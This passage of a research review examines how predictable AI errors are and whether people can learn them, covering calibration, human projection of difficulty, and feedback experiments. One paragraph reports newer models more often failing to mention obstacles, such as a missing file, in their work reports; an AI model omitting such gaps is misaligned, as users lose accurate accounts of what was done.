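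Kelly and colleagues gave people one question from each family, so we don't know how one person would do on all four. Human errors may be less regular than Schneier and Sanders suppose. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people easily predict that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but often fail to see that it will cool when it is on the table instead. The two questions differ by one word, and models have trouble with the same one. Inattention doesn't explain people's errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat them when they saw the same question again, and some defended their wrong answers.

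Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In families where at least three of the 18 models Kelly tested failed, the worst question drew 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed a random one. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while hardly any failed the other three. Experience with one model can therefore help somewhat with another, but it can't replace testing. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested 12 models on commonsense traps, the models whose failures overlapped most were all weaker open-weight models. The five pairs with the least overlap all included Claude Opus 4.7.

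### Do AI errors vary like a tired person's?

People make more errors at the end of a long shift, and their colleagues can anticipate this. Models don't tire, but the same request can succeed once and fail the next time for no visible reason. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and turned off random word choice where the model allowed it, but the results still varied. One possible cause is that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can depend on how busy the server is, and a tiny difference early in a long task can grow.

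To measure this variation, they took each task's success rate *p* and calculated (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Scores were low for all 15 models, the newest of which date from mid-2026. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of attempting a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so watching one run gives only limited help in predicting the next.

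Models have improved much more on short, easy questions. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family of questions only if a model answered all of them correctly every time, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors also differ in kind from those of weaker models. Its chance of getting a question right was 97.9% for at least one of four tries and 97.5% for all four, so it answered almost every question either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%. Asking a question again would often expose an error by the small model but almost never one by GPT-6.2 Astra. But a user who has seen GPT-6.2 Astra fail a question can expect it to fail that question again.

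Results on long tasks remain much less repeatable. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of a set of tasks on unfamiliar software. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15 of those (about 42%). Claude Opus 5.5 did so at least once on 47 tasks but every time on only nine (19%). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from repeated runs, in which an agent passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those every time. An agent that has completed a task once could therefore easily fail when given the same task again.

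Reduced reasoning is probably the nearest thing a model has to fatigue, and users can often set how much reasoning it does. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score for whole families of mathematical questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on pictures fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A hurried person also makes more mistakes in arithmetic, so this change is fairly easy to anticipate. But one product can then have two error patterns, and a user who has learned to trust its mathematical answers at high effort would be badly wrong about them at low effort.

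### Do AI systems warn of their errors?

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse when judging a system's confidence reports. A system is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, and it discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An assistant that is right on 80 tasks in 100 and reports 80% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the 20 errors.

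Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, had generally improved on simulated customer service but not on general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Schneier and Sanders's point about confidence is therefore no longer true in general, but it still applies to much open-ended work. Poor discrimination is a more serious problem for users than poor calibration. They might learn to read "95% sure" as "about 70%", but they still can't tell right answers from wrong ones if both come with the same number.

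*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathers many earlier findings of overconfidence. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, every model in the original study stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. In medical reasoning, leading models invented or distorted information in 23.4% of tasks and expressed high confidence even then. Another study found models three times less likely than people to ask what a request meant. Of these findings, this one matters most for working together, because a colleague's question is often the first sign that something is about to go wrong. The paper argues for a position, however, and some of its evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced.

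Hedges in ordinary prose are another possible warning of error. According to Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so these figures can't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. Most of the failures came without a hedge, so the absence of one is little assurance that an answer is correct. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses.

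People don't always signal that they might be wrong either. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. Schneier and Sanders are probably right that someone who can't do calculus will usually admit it, because people tend to know which subjects they never learned. But people have no such cue when a question has a false premise or looks familiar, and in those cases they differ less from AI.

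Agents can also fail to warn users in ways unrelated to confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent is asked to summarise five contracts and can open only four, every sentence of its summary may be correct, and the user would find the gap only by comparing the summary with the original request. People working together are normally expected to say when they can't do their part, so few would think to check a colleague's report for this kind of omission. OpenAI says that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the problem. The models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

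### Which AI errors are regular enough to learn?

People can learn to anticipate an error only if it recurs and they can recognise the risky cases before seeing the result. Many AI errors now meet both conditions. Many models are prone to miscounting overlapping objects in a photograph, and anyone can see when objects overlap. Many are also prone to error on a well-known riddle with one detail changed, which users can anticipate if they notice the change. In the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, so a supervisor would know to check the amounts first. In Kelly and colleagues' test, models slipped on a simple text procedure in 132 cases, and in 42 of these the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one. Nearly all of the 132 cases came from the smallest models, whose users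 could easily catch this kind of error by comparing the last line of the working with the answer.

Rules like these help users only partly. Someone who checked every picture question in Kelly and colleagues' test would find roughly three quarters of the wrong answers, but would have to check 58% of the questions. Checking the same number at random would find 58% of the wrong answers, so the rule is better, but not much better. A narrower rule would save more work, but errors become irregular among near-identical questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, the traps that sounded most natural were neither harder nor easier for models than the rest.

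Of the differences Schneier and Sanders described, the randomness in when errors occur has shrunk the most, at least for short questions and the best models. Calibration has also improved. But agents still succeed at a large task on one run and fail on the next, and a model's confidence is still a poor guide to which open-ended tasks went wrong. AI systems also still fail on different problems than people do, and in the strongest models this difference may have grown. This is less of an obstacle to learning than it sounds, because an error quite unlike a human one can still happen on the same kind of problem every time. A newcomer would not guess that a system that can solve entrance-exam mathematics miscounts keys on a ring, but someone who has used it for a while might well know.

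## What do people expect of an AI before they know it?

Someone who has just started using an AI system has no record of its mistakes but still has to decide what to check. They do have long experience of what other people find hard. *Human projection* means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, worked out what follows from this assumption and tested it in two laboratory experiments and one with a parenting chatbot.

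### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

Dreyfuss and Raux start from how people judge one another's competence, which resembles how testing organisations estimate pupils' proficiency. In their "ability model", each person has a single level of ability in a subject and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. People with low ability can do most easy tasks but few hard ones, so succeeding at a hard task is good evidence of high ability. People with high ability hardly ever fail easy tasks, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability.

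Suppose a manager thinks a new bookkeeper is equally likely to be skilled or weak. A skilled bookkeeper gets 98% of easy entries and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. The manager sees whether one entry is right and updates the estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

| What the manager sees | Chance of this if able | Chance of this if weak | New belief that the bookkeeper is able (was 50%) | Expected success on the next hard entry (was 40%) |
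|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy entry | 2% | 20% | 9% | 24% |
| Failure on a hard entry | 40% | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy entry | 98% | 80% | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard entry | 60% | 20% | 75% | 50% |

A mistake on an easy entry lowers the manager's expectations, even about hard entries, more than a mistake on a hard one does. This reasoning is sound when the bookkeeper is human.

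Judging a program's failures by how hard the task is for people is misleading when its errors have nothing to do with human difficulty. Suppose a good program gets 10% of entries wrong and a poor one 30%, whether the entries are easy or hard for people. Any failure should lower the manager's belief that the program is good from 50% to 25%. A manager who used the figures for people would lower it to 9% after an easy failure, which is too harsh, and only to 33% after a hard one, which is too lenient.

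People may also project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that a person attributes to the AI as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

A person's λ ranges from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. One way to derive this formula is to assume that people have only vague information about which tasks are hard for an AI and fill the gap with what they know about humans. The vaguer their information, the higher λ is, so good information about a system should reduce projection.

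### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics results

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international series of school tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them and failed around a fifth at every level of difficulty, including the problems that almost everyone solved. That model is long obsolete and current ones solve nearly all school mathematics, so the experiment shows how people make inferences rather than what AI can do now.

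Each participant attempted ten problems and estimated the chance that another solver had answered them correctly, with a small payment for accuracy. The other solver was ChatGPT for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for 222 others. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it did about equally well on both, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Expectations of other people fell much further, from about 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest.

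The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people project only partly, but at least part of the difference may come from a belief that computers are good at mathematics. Among people who predicted human results, the most optimistic tenth gave estimates with almost the same slope (0.35 points for each point of difficulty, against 0.32 for ChatGPT).

In another part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, then estimated again. Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on one of the easiest problems lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects match the theory, but the problem's difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure.

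### Deciding what to delegate

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects fully can still misjudge an AI no matter how many of its results they see. Suppose a firm gives an AI only the problems that people find hard. If the AI does better than the staff, the firm concludes that it has more ability, expects it to do better on easy problems too, and hands those over. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether. Using the AI for only one kind of problem is therefore never stable, even when it is the most profitable choice. Using no AI is always stable, because the firm then sees no results that could change its mind. In their model, when the technology improves over time, such a firm adopts AI late and then uses it too widely.

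In the experiment, 117 participants each decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were "blue", which people solved 78% of the time, and half were "green", which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green.

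Some participants met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if somebody were typing them. Others met a "black box", which the instructions described without any human terms. In the first group, 34% gave Morgan both kinds of problem, while 15% of the second group gave both kinds to the black box. The best choice was also more common with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%).

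These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier run with 309 participants, there was also less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so in the later run they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers allowed for that.

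Over-adoption also did little harm here. The best division of 20 problems would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, the AI alone 13.2 and people alone 10.1. A participant who gave every problem to Morgan would therefore lose 1.2 correct answers on average, compared with 4.3 for one who refused to use it.

### When an error makes no human sense

The chatbot experiment tested a different kind of projection. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers each question with the closest match from a stock of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. Its measure of similarity differs from a person's, and some of its mistakes look absurd. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while a comparison of baby food brands is just as useless and much stranger.

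Dreyfuss and Raux looked through about 2,200 real conversations and chose five pairs in which two users had asked the same thing and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one mistake than the other. The researchers then recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or hoped to have one. Everyone saw the same three good answers, followed by two errors. About half of the participants saw two of the more reasonable errors, and the rest saw two of the less reasonable ones.

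Trust fell in both groups, but about 75% more among those who saw unreasonable errors. Their estimate of how often Dewey answers correctly fell about 80% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is better evidence.

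Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the difference. Users rate most of Dewey's answers as very useful, which suggests that the group that lost more trust judged it less accurately. But the experiment measured only overall trust in Dewey. Participants didn't have to say which questions it was likely to misunderstand, so a large fall in trust doesn't mean they had learned where to be careful.

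### Does an easy mistake always cost more trust?

The effect had already appeared in 2006, in two experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it either missed targets or raised false alarms, and did so either on difficult trials only or on both kinds. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where people most need help. They also performed worse overall than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

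*Learning From the Slips of Others*, which studied brain activity in people observing automated agents, offers a simpler explanation than the ability model. A mistake stands out more when the observer could easily have done the task. People would then notice more of the errors on easy tasks, whereas in the ability model they draw a stronger conclusion from each one. Noticing can't be the whole explanation, because Dreyfuss and Raux told their participants whether ChatGPT's answer was correct. In ordinary use the two effects probably combine.

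The closest recent test did not find the expected loss of reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bids measure reliance in money, because bidding more is worthwhile only if you expect the tool to succeed more often.

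People who saw one error bid 27 cents on average, those who saw three bid 24, and those who saw five bid 21. Those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each additional error lowered bids by about 1.5 cents, so a gap of a cent or two would not be negligible, and the experiment was too small to rule it out. In questionnaires before and after the task, easy errors did reduce people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did, so their attitudes and bids differed a little, as trust and reliance often do.

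People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI reacted most like Dreyfuss and Raux's participants. After five errors, they bid significantly less if the errors had been on easy diagrams. People who followed the subject more closely made no such distinction, perhaps because they had already heard that AI fails at simple things. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, projection may weaken as the public learns more about AI, even among people who have never used a particular system.

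Anthis and colleagues suggest another reason for their result. They distinguish how well an AI's error pattern matches people's expectations from how clearly people can see the pattern. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. Similarly, "it fails on simple diagrams" is an odd rule, but it is easy to see and no harder to use than "it fails on complex diagrams". The parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food had no such rule, which could explain why strange errors put them off. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by making the same odd errors easier or harder to recognise as a pattern.

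### What people infer from one answer to the next

Projection is one way to guess where a system will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this guess from a single answer.

In their mathematical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, since it can do everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it solve advanced problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics.

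Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The user gives the limited model only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers, but gives the more capable model all 30 questions and gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If a right answer earns 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, as in the earlier example, the user earns 40 cents with the limited model and loses 80 with the more capable one. Unless somebody tells them about the gap, the user is better off with the limited model.

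Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of what people infer from a language model's answers, covering 79 kinds of task, from law and moral philosophy to following players around a football pitch. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. People don't treat every answer as evidence of general ability, so the ability model applies only within a subject or between subjects that seem related. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. In predictions based on these data, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer.

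Some inferences were reasonable but wrong. People who saw the model Llama-2 70B correctly work out who was playing in which position after a series of swaps became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question, but it couldn't.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched what each model got right and wrong. They trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate the participants' revisions, so they did not have to ask people about every model. The score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and the weight on wrong answers can vary. With equal weights, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, came last with 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they would for someone who uses a model only when 99% sure of it, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379.

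The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal in the simulation suggests only that GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, not that its users would suffer more of them. The gap of 0.013 is small, and at this setting the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong. It doesn't reflect the number of such questions, and GPT-4 had fewer. All eight models are now old, and the participants saw only one answer before they judged. The calculus example still shows how extra ability can do harm if it leads people to trust a model with tasks it can't do.

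### Is human difficulty a good first guess?

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. A new user knows very little about how an AI works, and the alternative to projection is to learn about each kind of task separately. Someone who uses an assistant for 50 kinds of task and wants to see 20 answers of each kind before judging would need 1,000 answers. Projection gives a usable guess immediately. Whether that is worth the errors it causes depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for people match those that are hard for the AI.

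People seem to project their own preferences onto AI much as they do onto one another. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which options an AI or other people would choose in a series of decision problems. They relied on their own preferences to a similar extent for both, but their average predictions were much more accurate for people.

For some tasks, how hard people find a problem predicts AI mistakes reasonably well. *RIDE* (2025) compared models' accuracy on competition mathematics with difficulty ratings made for people and found a correlation of about −0.52, so models tended to do worse on problems with higher ratings. *HUME* (2025) compared people's and models' scores on 19 combinations of text task and language and found a correlation of 0.52 overall and 0.47 for GPT-5. A user who knew nothing else about these models would do better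 to check the tasks people find hard than to check at random. Many mistakes would still surprise them. For example, in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a quiz question, while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

Projection doesn't necessarily become less accurate as models improve. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word*, human difficulty was a better guide to the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, than to those of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Checking only the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts got wrong, about a fifth of the total, would catch roughly 53% of Sol's errors and 36% of GPT-4.1's. Sol made far fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were on these puzzles. This happened even though Sol'sAccuracy varied less with human difficulty. It scored about 23 percentage points higher on the puzzles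 that all three human attempts got right than on those that all three got wrong, compared with nearly 48 points for GPT-4.1.

It had also become a worse guide to how many errors to expect. Someone who assumed that Sol would do as badly as people on the hardest puzzles would reject many correct answers. This problem is now extreme in school mathematics. The participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to fail a third of the hardest problems. Anyone who still expects this of the best current models will check a lot of work and find very few errors.

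Projection does the most harm on tasks that seem too easy to need checking. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, models got 89% of the original questions right when all four people had solved them, and 93% when one of the four had failed. Within this set of questions, chosen because models tend to fail them, people's success on a question was no reason to expect the AI to succeed. A user who never checks easy tasks won't see these errors, and so has no reason to stop assuming that the AI can do them.

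## Can people learn an AI's error pattern from experience?

A wrong first guess about an AI's errors matters less if people correct it as they see results. They have the best chance of correcting it with *ground-truth feedback*, which means learning afterwards whether the system's answer was correct. In experiments that gave this feedback promptly, most people learned simple error patterns within a few dozen examples. Patterns with a random element were much harder to learn, and people tended to learn how good a system was overall before they learned where it failed.

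### Learning where Marvin fails

In the game that Bansal and colleagues built, players judged which objects on an assembly line were defective. The objects varied in shape, size and colour. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each one, and players could either accept it or press a "compute" button that found the right answer but earned nothing. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier 100-task example. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random and didn't expect players to work it out, so the only way to score well was to learn when Marvin was wrong. They hired 25 players for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

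In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The log of one player's choices shows how she gradually worked this out. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, she soon began to override Marvin on those. But she kept accepting its answers about small blue circles and lost money on several before she learned to override those too. She then made another mistake on a small red circle. After that, she overrode Marvin on every small circle and played perfectly. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

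For much of the game, her rule was too narrow. A player's rule can also be too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects, including squares. With these payoffs, a player whose rule is too narrow loses 16 cents for each error she misses, while a player whose rule is too broad loses 4 cents for each good answer she rejects. She would therefore have lost less money by starting with too much distrust and narrowing her rule later.

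On average, players' choices moved closer to those of someone who knew Marvin's error boundary. But Bansal and colleagues had removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who tried and didn't learn. The results show that attentive people can learn such a pattern, but they don't show what share of people do.

### What makes a pattern learnable?

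Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. One reason is that a second rule and extra features both increase the number of possibilities a player has to consider. If each of *n* features has two possible values, there are 2*n*(*n* − 1) rules that combine two features, as "red squares" does. The number of ways to pick two such rules grows much faster as *n* increases.

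| Visible features | Possible rules like "red squares" | Possible pairs of such rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 66 |
| 5 | 40 | 780 |
| 10 | 180 | 16,110 |
| 20 | 760 | 288,420 |

However, when the number of features stayed the same, players did better if a single rule had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. A system that fails on one narrow kind of case may therefore be easier to work with than one that fails on a broad kind, even though the narrow kind takes longer to describe.

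Randomness made learning hardest when it affected both objects that fitted the rule and objects that didn't. In three versions, Marvin was always right about objects that didn't fit the rule, and wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of those that did. The share of players who made the correct decision rose over time in all three, though more randomness made learning harder. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of players who made the correct decision stayed near 50%.

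If an AI errs only on objects that fit the pattern, a single mistake about a large square shows that "small circles" can't be the whole rule. If it also errs on some objects outside the pattern, no single result can rule out a suspected rule, and the player has to keep count. The fourth pattern was still strong. Someone who already suspected small circles could tell an error rate of 85% from one of 15% after seeing only about ten small circles and ten other objects. The players struggled because they didn't know which objects to compare.

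The payoffs may also have contributed. In the fourth version, accepting Marvin's answer about an object outside the rule earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions, so even a player who understood Marvin perfectly had little to gain from trusting it. Little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

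### Learning to read a system's confidence

A system's stated confidence can also help distinguish its errors from its correct answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what an AI's confidence means when the stated figures are misleading. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour was most common and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether their judgment was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge the AI's answer.

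The AI was right half the time in all four versions, but the link between its confidence and its accuracy differed in each. Someone who knew that link exactly could have correctly judged whether the AI was right on 97% of its answers.

| How the AI stated its confidence | When to believe it | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
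| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted to an overconfident or underconfident AI about as well as to a standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. The reversed version was much harder. Participants began below chance because they believed the AI when it sounded sure, and 44% never learned, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. Li and Steyvers defined failing to learn as not exceeding 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials.

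To explain these results, Li and Steyvers model how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into a belief that the answer is right, *v*:

logit(*v*) = *b* + *w* × logit(*c*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The number *b* is baseline trust, which determines what the person believes when the AI reports 50% confidence. The number *w* measures how strongly the person responds to changes in the AI's reported confidence. If *w* is 0, the person ignores the reported confidence, and if it is negative, the person trusts the AI less when it reports higher confidence.

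After each answer, the person compares their belief with the result, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

new *b* = *b* + α × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + α × (*g* − *v*) × logit(*c*)

The learning rate α sets how much one result counts. Li and Steyvers estimate separate rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers, but a single illustrative rate of 0.18 is enough to show how the rule works.

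They estimate that participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69 on average. Suppose the AI gives an answer with 90% confidence. The logit of 0.9 is about 2.20, so the logit of the person's belief that the answer is correct is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which corresponds to 89%. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the surprise is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.16, to 0.44. The response to confidence falls by 0.16 × 2.20 = 0.35, to 0.34. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person's belief is about 76%.

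The table continues the calculation for an AI that gives three wrong answers in a row, all with 90% confidence.

| Wrong answers so far | *b* | *w* | Belief at 90% confidence | Belief at 50% confidence | Belief at 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 89% | 65% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 76% | 61% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 44% | 55% | 65% |

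In this model, a person who sees only confident mistakes also becomes more willing to believe unconfident answers. This is appropriate if the AI's confidence is reversed, but if the AI is only overconfident, the person needs to see results at other levels of confidence to correct the error. The rule also explains why people learn more from errors than from successes when trust is high. If the first answer had been right, the person's belief in answers given with 90% confidence would have risen only from 89% to 90%.

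In the reversed version, learners adjusted *w* after a wrong answer at an estimated rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015 for non-learners. From the starting values above, a single confident mistake would take a learner's *w* from 0.69 to about −0.29, but a non-learner's only to 0.66. By the end, non-learners had an average *w* of almost exactly 0, meaning they had stopped using confidence as a guide but hadn't learned to use it in reverse.

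With the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while *w* rose to nearly 3. These averages imply that people ended up believing the AI when it reported more than about 66% confidence. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had corrected most, but not all, of their initial overtrust. The model correctly predicts only 75% of participants' individual choices.

People can therefore learn to discount inflated confidence figures if they see enough results. But in this experiment the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which is often not true of agents on open-ended tasks.

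### Predicting the failures of a real system

Marvin and the dot-counting AI were simulations whose errors the researchers had designed. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used a real model, called Vicki, that answered questions about pictures. Some of its errors had regular causes. When asked about the colour of a small object, it often gave the most prominent colour in the picture, and it tended to answer "2" to "How many" questions. It also could not reject a question that made no sense, so when asked what people were doing in a picture with no people in it, it would still name an activity.

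A group of 88 people new to Vicki expected it to answer about 75% of questions correctly, but it got about 62% right. They were particularly optimistic about questions with a number as the answer, although models of this kind were poor at counting.

To test whether practice helped, the researchers gave each person a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. For the first 50 pictures, some people immediately learned how Vicki had done. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. People who had received feedback correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. In a harder version, people had to predict Vicki's exact answer from 1,000 possibilities, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Always choosing Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so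 people given feedback had learned more than which answer was most common.

Predicting a system's answers can help people predict when it will be wrong. Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Someone who has noticed this can expect Vicki to fail on pictures of rain, even without knowing how it works.

An attempt to make the patterns more obvious made people's predictions worse. Some people practised on groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed that answer 69% of the time during practice, but only 42% of the time when tested on single pictures. Those who had practised on single pictures scored 51% on the test. Looking for what a group of pictures had in common seems to have distracted people from the details of each one.

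Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some people both feedback and Vicki's confidence in its top five answers. Adding the confidence figures did not significantly improve people's predictions, perhaps because the figures were hard to use. A simple cut-off on Vicki's confidence in its top answer correctly predicted whether it would succeed only 60% of the time, hardly better than always predicting success (58%).

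The experiment was small, with just 14 people in each condition, two for each of seven questions. Each person also had to learn how Vicki handled only one question. Someone who uses a system for many kinds of question has to learn several patterns at once and gets fewer examples of each in the same number of trials. Still, people learned something about a real system's errors from only 50 examples.

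### Why overall trust is easier to learn than weak spots

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined what people learn when a system has several strengths and weaknesses. They gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a teammate, who was either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the participants then saw both actual scores. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human teammates.

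Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even at the end, they rated the stronger AI about 0.6 questions above a person who was equally good.

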